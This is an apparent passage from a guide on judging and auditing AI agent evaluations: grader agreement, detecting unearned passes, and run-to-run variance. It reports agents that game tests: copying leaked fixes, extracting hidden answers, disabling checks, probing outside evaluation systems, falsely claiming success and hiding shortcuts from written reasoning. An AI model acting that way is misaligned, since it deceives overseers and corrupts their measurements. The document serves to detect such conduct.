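People pass 92% of the trials and the judge passes 94%. By chance, both would pass a trial 86.5% of the time (0.92 × 0.94) and both would fail it 0.5% of the time (0.08 × 0.06), for an expected agreement of 87.0%. The observed agreement is 90.0%, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so this judge is poor, and it missed six of the eight real failures. A judge that passed every trial would have agreed with people 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

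If half of the trials had been failures and the errors had been evenly divided, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. So an evaluator needs to know how many trials passed to interpret an agreement rate. The full table is also worth publishing, because kappa doesn't show whether the errors are mostly false passes or false fails.

With only eight failures in the sample, the estimate of how many failures the judge misses is also very rough. A team can add more failed trials to the sample, but it should then report the false-pass and false-fail rates separately, since overall agreement will depend on how many failures it added. If the team rewrites the rubric after looking at the errors, it needs fresh trials to test the new version.

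How high kappa should be is partly a matter of convention. Caban uses Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two graders, and proposes at least 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is released. Caban admits that some of the proposed thresholds are round numbers. Of the 55 papers in Caban's survey, which was not a random sample, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance, so they can't be compared with these thresholds.

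For MyPCBench, Jang and colleagues rely on an audit of the same grading method on Odysseys, their earlier benchmark of web tasks. The audit gives some reassurance about the method, but it didn't cover MyPCBench's applications and rubric items, which are new.

### A judge that agreed with people

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 120 tasks from professional work, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one, an engineer on a chip team has to work out which upstream bug fixes affect the team's processor, adapt them and write to customers about the remaining faults. The judge is an agent built on DeepSeek V4 Flash. It opens the submitted files and the records in the simulated applications and checks them against a list of items.

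Human graders and the judge agreed on 96.86% of the 732 items they both graded. The judge also graded another set of 556 items three times from scratch and gave the same verdict every time on 553 of them (99.46%). The choice of model mattered little. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the human labels on 97.27% of the items and GPT-5.6 Sol on 95.49%, each in its own company's harness.

These are raw agreement rates, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how many items passed. Kappa would be about 0.83 if people and the judge each passed 90% of the items, but only 0.46 if they each passed 97%.

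Small errors also add up, because a submission passes only if every item does, and the average submission has about 27 items. If the judge independently rejected 3.14% of the items that a submission had satisfied, it would pass only 42% of perfect submissions (0.9686²⁷). The real figure is probably much higher, since some of the disagreements will be false passes and the errors may cluster in a few ambiguous items. But the benchmark's scores depend on agreement on whole submissions, and the paper reports agreement only on items. The submissions in the human check also had fewer items than usual, about 12 each.

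This judge grades results, not transcripts. It does well under favourable conditions, where the task's author has specified one expected outcome for each item and where to find the evidence, and the judge has tools to find it.

### Judges that missed false claims of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. In 9,876 customer-service trials from τ²-bench, agents did this in 45% of failures on airline tasks and 47% of failures on retail tasks. The rate varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

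Advani then gave about 300 of the transcripts to five model judges and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Advani measured the judges' performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false claim of success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses will score 0.5, and a perfect one will score 1.

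The highest score any judge reached was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judge a checklist, telling it to go through the conversation turn by turn, or showing it the benchmark's own specification of the task did not produce a higher score. The judges rated transcripts with confident phrases such as "has been successfully updated" as more complete whether or not the work was done. This is a serious weakness because false claims of success are made up of such phrases.

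The labels are imperfect. Advani counted a trial as a false claim if the benchmark failed it and the closing message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set". An agent that truthfully reported a refund but missed another part of the task could therefore be counted as making a false claim. Anthropic's corrections to the airline tasks showed that some of the benchmark's verdicts were also wrong. But bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole result, because even if 30% of the supposed false claims had been real successes, a perfect judge would have scored about 0.85.

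Advani also reports that the best judge scored only 0.54 on a second benchmark, AppWorld, which tests coding agents on everyday apps. That figure means much less than it seems to, because the test compared false claims of success with failures that the agent admitted, and included no real successes. The judges again had to say whether the agent had completed the task. The correct answer was always no, so even a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5.

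A simple text classifier did better than the judges on τ²-bench. It uses only which words and pairs of words occur in a transcript, and it scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, hardly better than the best judge's. It needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain to recover.

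The AUROC figures are the better way to compare the classifier with the judge, because they don't depend on the proportion of transcripts that contain false claims. Advani says that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false claims as the judge for the same amount of human review. If each method flags the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, the classifier finds 72% of the false claims and the judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's transcripts contained false claims, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false claims by flagging 10% of the transcripts.

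In a test environment, a database check avoids the problem. The weakness matters more when a team uses a model judge to monitor a live agent or to grade tasks that have no outcome check.

### How much the question matters

Some questions have no expected answer to grade against. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing.

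The researchers also found it difficult, at first agreeing with each other only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only the judgments the researchers were strongly confident in, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to an estimated 77%. The human figure therefore describes fairly clear cases, and the model still did much worse on them.

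These studies differ in many ways besides the question. The judges that Advani tested date from 2024 and 2025, while Zhao's team used models from 2026, so part of the gap may come from better models. Caban's survey allows a cleaner comparison, because the same graders answered different questions about the same papers. Caban and three language models each recorded which measure of agreement a paper reported, if any, and whether that measure suited the way the paper had collected its ratings. The graders' own agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.834 on the first question, which a reader can settle by finding the right sentence, and 0.536 on the second, which takes interpretation.

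A judge grading the item "the agent handled the refund professionally" has to decide what professional means. Replacing it with several more specific items, such as "the agent stated the refund amount before issuing it", will usually make the grades more reliable, though the new items may leave out some of what the designer meant by professional.

A judge needs a clear question and the evidence to answer it. Whether a refund exists is a clear question, but Advani's judges had to infer the answer from a conversation in which the agent said the refund existed, while Zhao's judge could open the records.

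### Consistent graders can be wrong

A judge can be consistently wrong. A string match that wrongly accepts "you will not save $54.04" will accept it on every run, and Caban notes that no measure of agreement between graders can expose this kind of error. Several judges can also agree on a wrong verdict because they share a weakness, such as trusting a confident closing message.

In Continual Learning Exam, the judge's verdicts changed on about 0.5% of items when it graded them again, but differed from people's on about 3%. Repeat votes by the same judge would presumably leave most of those disagreements in place. Finding them requires comparing the verdicts with a source the judge didn't influence, such as human labels or the database.

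Human labels have a similar limit. If the simulated customer behaves unlike any real one, people and the judge can agree perfectly about a conversation that would never happen. Caban tries to capture this with a formula that combines three stages of an evaluation:

*V*(total) ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ measures how well the tasks represent the ability being tested, *V*₂ how closely the simulated users and environment match real ones, and *V*₃ how well the grader agrees with an independent standard. An evaluation with values of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 would keep at most 42% of what Caban calls the valid signal. Caban presents this as a conceptual model, not a proved theorem.

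Multiplying the simulator's kappa by the grader's does work in a simple case. Suppose that half of all trials deserve to pass, that a bad simulator reverses the right result in a random 20% of them, and that the grader then reverses a random 20% of the results it receives. Each stage has a kappa of 0.6. The final verdict is right in 68% of trials, made up of 64% with no errors and 4% in which two errors cancel out. That gives a kappa of 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6.

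The formula no longer gives an upper limit when the simulator's and grader's errors are related. For example, if the grader detects and corrects every trial the simulator spoiled, its verdicts match the simulator's results only 80% of the time. The formula still gives 0.36, but every final verdict is right. Related errors can therefore make an evaluation better than the formula suggests. Caban warns that they can also make it worse, for instance when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results.

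The inputs are a bigger problem. Caban applies the model to five benchmark configurations but has no value of *V*₃ for any of them, so the model produces no result. At least one of the other values also looks wrong. The table gives τ-bench's retail tasks a *V*₁ of 0.62, but that figure comes from the airline score of the idle agent that Zhu and colleagues tested. The agent scored 6% on the retail tasks, which would make *V*₁ 0.94 by Caban's rule. The three quantities are worth checking separately, but there is little reason yet to trust their product.

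### When the grade becomes a training signal

Calibration measures how well a judge grades the transcripts that agents produce now. Those transcripts can change if a developer trains the agent on the judge's scores. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the agent gradually does more of what earns a high score. If it loses points when its transcript reveals a shortcut, it can avoid the penalty either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it.

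*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have wrongly thought it a great success. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

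This was one training run at one company, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models, though its direction is what one would expect from the incentive.

The incident affects how much an evaluator can conclude from an agent's written reasoning. If an agent writes that it is going to copy the expected answer from a test file, that is strong evidence of a shortcut, and the evaluator can confirm it by checking the next few commands. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of trials. If 11.2% of shortcuts go unmentioned, about 1.2% of the trials whose reasoning mentions no shortcut will still contain one. If 36.4% go unmentioned, about 3.9% will. The evaluator can't tell from the transcripts which rate applies, and would need to know whether the developer ever trained the model on its reasoning.

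A product team can have a milder version of the problem without training anything. If it tries twenty versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one whose transcripts the judge scores highest, it may pick instructions that make the agent sound more careful or say less about what it is doing. The team can guard against this with a second set of checks that it doesn't use to choose the instructions. These should preferably cover commands, file changes and final results, because an agent can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning much more easily than out of a log that the environment writes.

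## How can one tell whether a pass was earned?

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, the model often tried to raise its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete with 50% success. The estimate was 11.3 hours if trials in which the model tried to game its score counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as passes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

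A pass is earned if the agent did the work that the designer meant to test. The result can be correct even if the pass is unearned. A bug fix copied from a project's later history is a good fix, and more tests would find nothing wrong with it. But it shows only that the agent can find a fix someone has already written, and most users will bring bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

### How agents pass without doing the work

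When a task is built from an old code change, an agent can look up the solution, which exists in later versions of the project. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents do this. The study comes from Cursor, which has its own coding model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which trials had passed. In 57% of them, Opus found the accepted fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history stored with the code. Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of its passes.

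Jain then removed the later history and blocked web access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. About 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score (63% of 87.1) came from passes in which it retrieved the fix, but its score dropped only 14 points under the restrictions. It could evidently have solved most of those tasks without looking up the fix, though exposure in training may have helped. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

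Looking for an answer doesn't always lead to a pass. Shi reports that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from version history in 25% of the trials Datacurve examined, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Gemini models and none for GPT models. Yet Opus 4.6's score hardly fell in Jain's sealed environment. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from its task environments, and Datacurve did the same in version 1.1 of DeepSWE.

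Designers also accidentally leave answers where agents can find them. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, discovered that agents had found the answer to a computer-security exercise in a configuration file they weren't meant to read.

Earlier trials can leave answers behind too. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous trials of the same task. Starting every trial from a clean copy of the environment prevents this. It also keeps leftover files or a shortage of memory from making several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent.

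Other agents produce only what the grader checks for. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly didn't solve the general problem. In one task, a check inside the program was failing because of overlapping data. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but the agent disabled the check instead.

An agent can also benefit from a fault in the evaluation without looking for one. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Marius Buleandra of Anthropic. A new model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data analysis test. Buleandra was about to share the result with the company's researchers, but read the transcripts first. The new model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which is often sensible and here happened to avoid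 a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the harness. The new model may have earned all its passes, but the comparison was unfair if the defect caused some of the old model's failures.

CAISI's review, which mostly covered models from 2024 and 2025, found that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks but attempts were much more common. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on computer-security tasks. More capable models did not consistently try more or less often. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

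A reviewer has to examine what the agent did, because the agent's own account is unreliable. When AISI asked models that had cheated whether they had done anything suspicious, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, turned this kind of review into a routine that runs after a benchmark has finished. Their software leaves the recorded score unchanged and adds a verdict beside it, based on four checks:

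1. *Re-run the grader.* The software applies the benchmark's own grader to the output that the agent saved. The result must again be a full pass.
2. *Trace the answer.* The software uses the reference answer to identify the values that earned credit, then searches the transcript for their source. A value may come from a command's output, from a file or the prompt, or from text the agent typed. A value that a script computed counts as work. If a value has no clear source, GPT-5.5 judges it three times, and a majority must find that the agent should have computed it but didn't.
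3. *Compare the claim with the result.* The software checks the agent's closing message against the re-graded result. A pass fails this check if the agent claimed success despite a concrete defect.
4. *Repeat the trial five times.* All five scores must fall in the same band, which can be pass, partial credit or fail.

Two passes show how the checks work together. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task on annotating genetic variants. Regrading gave the same result, and the agent's claim of success was consistent with it. But the prompt contained the answer the agent was supposed to compute, and the agent had copied it. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the task, the agent passed three times and failed twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every check on a task on pricing financial options. All 60 credited values came from files it had read or commands it had run, and all five repeats got full marks.

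The main study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash in the same harness. Each model attempted 108 public tasks from Agents' Last Exam once, then repeated 50 of them five times. The combined verdict covers those 50 tasks, on which the benchmark had recorded 84 passes.

Sediqin and colleagues then applied the checks to all 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. They used public leaderboard trials from five configurations, built on Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. A pass can fail several checks, so the failures in this table overlap:

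| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed the re-run of the grader | 34 | 24 |
| Failed the tracing check | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the claim check | 7 | 12 |
| Changed band over five trials | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Most rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam were ones that the grader did not confirm or whose answers the software could not trace. Many of its tasks require particular values, which an agent can copy or make up. Terminal-Bench tasks often require working code, so there are fewer values to copy. The main problem there was that agents passed in some trials and failed in others.

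### How strict is the verdict?

The 22.6% counts some passes as failures only because the software could not check them, so it is not the share of passes that agents earned. For ten of the 84 passes, the grader could not run again offline. Without those ten, 19 of 74 passes, or 25.7%, cleared all four checks. On Terminal-Bench, eight passes came from tasks that need a graphics processor, and leaving them out raises the share from 42.2% to 44.2%.

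Another 23 passes on Agents' Last Exam became failures when the graders ran again. Chance probably doesn't explain the change, because the graders gave consistent verdicts when Sediqin and colleagues ran them repeatedly on the same output. But the mismatch doesn't show which verdict was right. The original pass could have been wrong, or a file the grader needed could have been missing the second time.

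The five repeats measure how reliable the agent is, which matters to anyone who will depend on it, but an agent can earn a pass on a task that it sometimes fails. If an agent does honest work and succeeds nine times in ten, it will pass all five repeats only 59% of the time (0.9 to the power of 5), so its original pass would fail this check about two times in five.

The study's counts allow a rough estimate of the result without the repeats. Between 125 and 142 of the 180 Terminal-Bench passes (69% to 79%) would have cleared the other three checks, so most gave no sign of a shortcut. On Agents' Last Exam, at most 35 of the 84 passes (42%) would have cleared them, so most would still have failed at least one check.

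The repeat check can also be too lenient, because the five new scores have to agree only with each other. Gemini's single trusted pass got full marks in the original trial and zero in all five repeats, and the software still counted it as stable. If the repeats had to match the original band, 18 of the 84 passes would have cleared the check, none of them Gemini's.

The tracing check misses most invented values that the agent's own code prints. Sediqin and colleagues planted reference answers in trials that the tracing software had cleared. The software flagged 36 of 38 trials in which the value had no source, but only two of 45 in which the agent's code had written the value, because a program that prints an invented number looks much like one that calculated it.

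Tracing might also reject honest work. An agent could have worked out a value in reasoning that the transcript does not record, guessed it from a few possibilities or remembered it from training. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 63 tracing verdicts against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld every one. This is good evidence that the transcripts contained no legitimate source for the values, but doesn't establish where the values came from. The study explicitly does not treat these verdicts as proof of intent to cheat.

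The claim check adds little independent evidence because it relies on the re-run of the grader. The samples are also too small to rank the agents. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5 kept eight of its 20 passes (95% confidence interval 22% to 61%), and Gemini kept one of 13 (1% to 33%). The pooled result is steadier, with 29 of 133 passes (21.8%) clearing all four checks after Sediqin and colleagues added three newer configurations.

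### Which transcripts to read

A team without this software can learn a lot by reading transcripts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, advise first deciding what the reading should establish, then making sure the necessary records exist. To judge whether an agent took a forbidden shortcut, a reviewer needs the agent's full instructions as well as its actions. The reviewer should also have the grader's verdict and the reference solution.

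A random sample of each agent's passes is a good start, because it gives an estimate of how common unearned passes are. If a reviewer reads 30 and finds none, a rate of 10% or more is unlikely, since 30 random passes would then all be clean only about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power of 30). A rate of 2% would still go unnoticed more often than not. To find rarer problems, the reviewer can add transcripts that look unusual. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest several kinds:

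- passes with surprisingly few steps, which may contain a shortcut;
- passes on hard tasks by an agent that fails easier ones;
- tasks on which the same agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails;
- trials with tool errors, or that stopped near a limit on steps or tokens;
- tasks that almost every agent fails, or that stronger agents fail more often than weaker ones.

When an agent passes, the reviewer should find where in the transcript it got the information that solved the task. A coding agent might have found its fix by reading and running the code, or by opening a page that contained the answer. A number in the final file might come from a calculation earlier in the transcript, or it might appear there for the first time. The reviewer should also look for code that treats the test's values as special cases, deleted checks, and claims that the tool results contradict. When an agent fails,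 the reviewer should check whether the tools worked, whether the agent refused the task, and whether the grader rejected a valid solution.

Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. They looked for tasks with very low success rates, had model judges assess the trials without seeing the original verdicts, and checked each task by hand. When they excluded the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 models. Part of this rise came from how they selected tasks to check, because removing tasks that agents nearly always fail raises the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. A team that reads only failures will tend to correct its scores upwards, so it should read passes just as carefully.

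When transcripts are long, it is hard to read enough of them. Searching for keywords can help, but Dubois and colleagues found that searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed many refusals because models worded them in many ways. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a model reviewer that flags too much, such as every use of a web search, and having people remove the false alarms. CAISI's model reviewers became more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. As with any model judge, someone also has to check a sample of the transcripts the reviewer did not flag.

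When an agent's score changes between two versions, it helps to compare their transcripts for the same task. Arize suggests finding the tasks whose results changed, then the first tool call or observation where the two trials diverged. Buleandra made such a comparison and found the habit of limiting queries.

### What to do about a suspicious pass

If the agent broke a clear rule to pass, the trial should count as a failure. CAISI suggests that evaluators can find and discard such trials by hand when they are rare, but should have the scoring automatically fail them when they are common. Discarding trials is risky if the violations are concentrated in certain tasks. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left, and the 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

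If the environment contained the answer, the task needs repairing, and every agent in the comparison should attempt it again. Only changing the old passes to failures can underrate an agent. Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32% if Jain had given a failing grade to every trial in which it retrieved a fix, but it scored 73.0% in the sealed environment.

An unclear rule also calls for a change to the task. On one of its security benchmarks, CAISI told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it thought they could reasonably download and study the affected program. It rewrote the rule to allow this and to forbid looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. The old wording would have put agents that read it strictly at a disadvantage, so correcting it was fairer than failing the agents that read it loosely.

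Some findings should be reported without changing the score. If an agent tried a shortcut but still failed the task, its score isn't inflated, but a company considering the agent would want to know about the attempt. It would also want to know if an agent earned a pass but seems to have recognised the test, since the agent might behave differently in ordinary use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. If reasonable people disagree about whether a shortcut was legitimate, the evaluator can publish one score that allows it and one that doesn't, as METR did.

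Publishing transcripts lets outsiders make these judgments too. SWE-bench hosts the transcripts of leaderboard submissions, so when people discovered the version-history loophole, they could check how much it had affected earlier results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had been running SWE-bench Verified without internet access, unlike CAISI.

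## How many trials are needed when results differ from run to run?

An agent can pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next, so a score based on one trial per task depends partly on luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much by running twelve configurations ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. The configurations combined three models, two agent harnesses and two sampling settings.

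When each configuration was run ten times without changes, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in one harness. The standard deviation, which measures how far a single run typically falls from the average, was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, two runs of the same agent will differ by at least two points about a third of the time. A two-point lead on a leaderboard with one run per agent is therefore weak evidence that the leading agent is better.

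### How trials come apart

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely one. In theory, every trial at temperature 0 should be identical.

Scores still varied at temperature 0, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a rounding difference can change which token is most probable. Two trials typically first differed within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in one harness, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0.

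Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a trivial difference can grow. In one task, the agent had to change how programs loop over the pages of a list in the web framework Django. Two trials at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. In the first trial, the model then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class", looked only in the file where it expected to find the class, and inserted its code in the wrong place. In the second, it wrote "Let me check the Django source code", searched the whole directory and solved the task.

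The models in this study are smaller than today's best, and the highest average score was about 64%. Stronger models are more consistent on easy tasks, but evaluators now give them harder and longer ones. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business software, most of which take more than 100 steps. For four models, taking the best of three trials raised the average score, which gives partial credit, by about eight points over a single trial. The best models fully completed only four tasks (3.8%) and several others completed two, a difference too small to rank the models by.

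*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of the agent configurations it tested finished their task in some runs but not in others. The figure ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task. An overall score can hide this instability. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one agent's score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

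### At least once, or every time

Two measures summarize success over repeated trials. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate, pass@1. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

An evaluator who has run a task *m* times, with *c* successes, can estimate both by asking what would happen if someone picked *k* of those trials at random:

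pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is 0 if *b* is larger than *a*. Suppose an agent passes 7 of 10 trials and *k* is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three trials, only one picks all three failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. In 35, all three trials are successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Cubing the observed 70% pass rate would give 34.3%, but cubing overestimates pass^3 on average, because an observed rate that is too high by chance raises the cube by more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

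To calculate pass^k for a whole suite, the evaluator calculates it for each task and averages the results. Raising the suite's average score to the power of *k* gives the wrong answer. Suppose a suite has two tasks, one that the agent always passes and one that it passes half the time, for an average score of 75%. The agent passes all three trials 100% of the time on the first task and 12.5% of the time on the second, so pass^3 is about 56%. Cubing the average gives 42%. Anthropic explains pass^k by cubing 75%, which is correct for a single task with that success rate.

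The error can be very large. In the tests reported by *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single trials. Raised to the power of 8, this would be 5%, but the model's actual pass^8 was 44%, because there were many tasks that it passed every time. Here are the results for four of the models, each of which had eight trials per task:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
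| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra have the same average. Astra solved more tasks at least once, while Sol had somewhat more tasks that it never failed, though chance could explain the five-point gap in pass^8. The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be even larger over more trials. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, reports that GPT-5.4 had a pass@20 of 91.1% and a pass^20 of 30.6%.

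pass@k suits work where the user can try several times and recognise a good result, such as code that comes with reliable tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each program on flights the agents had never seen. They found that picking the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt. But they first had to reject attempts that broke the rules on the use of data. Only 10 of 312 runs did so, but those 10 included the seven highest scores. Someone who simply chose the best score would often have chosen a violation.

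Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that serve customers, who expect the agent to work every time. Each customer normally gets one trial, so the share who get good service is pass@1. Comparing pass^k with pass@1 shows whether the failures are predictable. Suppose one agent succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of request, and another always succeeds on 80% of the kinds and always fails on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 80%, but pass^8 is 17% for the first agent and 80% for the second. An airline could deploy the second agent and send the kinds of requests it can't handle to human staff.

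In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of consistency that is separate from ability. If an agent's success rate on a task is *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and its consistency on the suite is the average over tasks. A task the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, a task it passes 90% of the time scores 0.64, and a task it passes half the time scores 0. Because an agent that fails every trial is perfectly consistent, consistency has to be read alongside the success rate. Measuring it also requires repeated trials, since one trial per task always gives a consistency of 1. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that a broader reliability score, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy.

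All of these measures assume that the trials resemble the agent's future use. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, points out that pass^k is the probability that *k* new trials all succeed only if the trials are independent and the setup stays the same. The trials are not independent if, for example, an overloaded server makes several fail together. Repeated trials on one setup also cannot reveal an error that affects all of them equally, such as too short a time limit.

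### Luck in the trials and luck in the tasks

Suppose the airline's team has 100 tasks, and its agent passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Its true average is 60%, but the measured score could differ because the trials might go unusually well or badly. It could also differ because the 100 tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask, and another hundred could have been easier or harder.

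Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to combine the two. For *N* tasks with *K* trials each, where *pᵢ* is the agent's success rate on task *i*:

variance of the score = [Var(*pᵢ*) + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *K*] / *N*

Var(*pᵢ*) measures how much the success rates differ between tasks. Each rate here is 30 points from the average, so Var(*pᵢ*) is 0.3², or 0.09. The other term measures the randomness in a single trial, and averages 0.15 (half of 0.9 × 0.1 plus half of 0.3 × 0.7). With one trial per task, the variance of the measured score is (0.09 + 0.15) / 100, or 0.0024. Its square root is the standard error, 4.9 points. The true average will be within about two standard errors of the measured score 95% of the time.

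If the team cares only about these 100 tasks, there is no luck in choosing them, and the Var(*pᵢ*) term drops out:

| Trials per task | Standard error for tasks like these in general | Standard error for these 100 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| No limit | 3.0 points | 0 |

Which column to use depends on the claim. A team that wants to know whether yesterday's change made the agent worse on its regular tests can use the smaller figures. Someone who claims that the agent handles 60% of airline requests needs the larger ones, and no number of repeats will bring that standard error below 3.0 points. The real error may be larger still, because the formula treats the tasks as a random sample of real requests, and most suites are not sampled that way.

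A common mistake is to treat 100 tasks with five trials each as 500 independent results. This gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which is too small for a claim about tasks in general and too large for a claim about these 100 tasks. Miller warns against this and recommends averaging each task's trials first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives the mistaken formula for confidence intervals, although it uses task averages elsewhere.

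Their main proposal is to report the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in single trials that comes from differences between tasks:

intraclass correlation = Var(*pᵢ*) / [Var(*pᵢ*) + mean of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]

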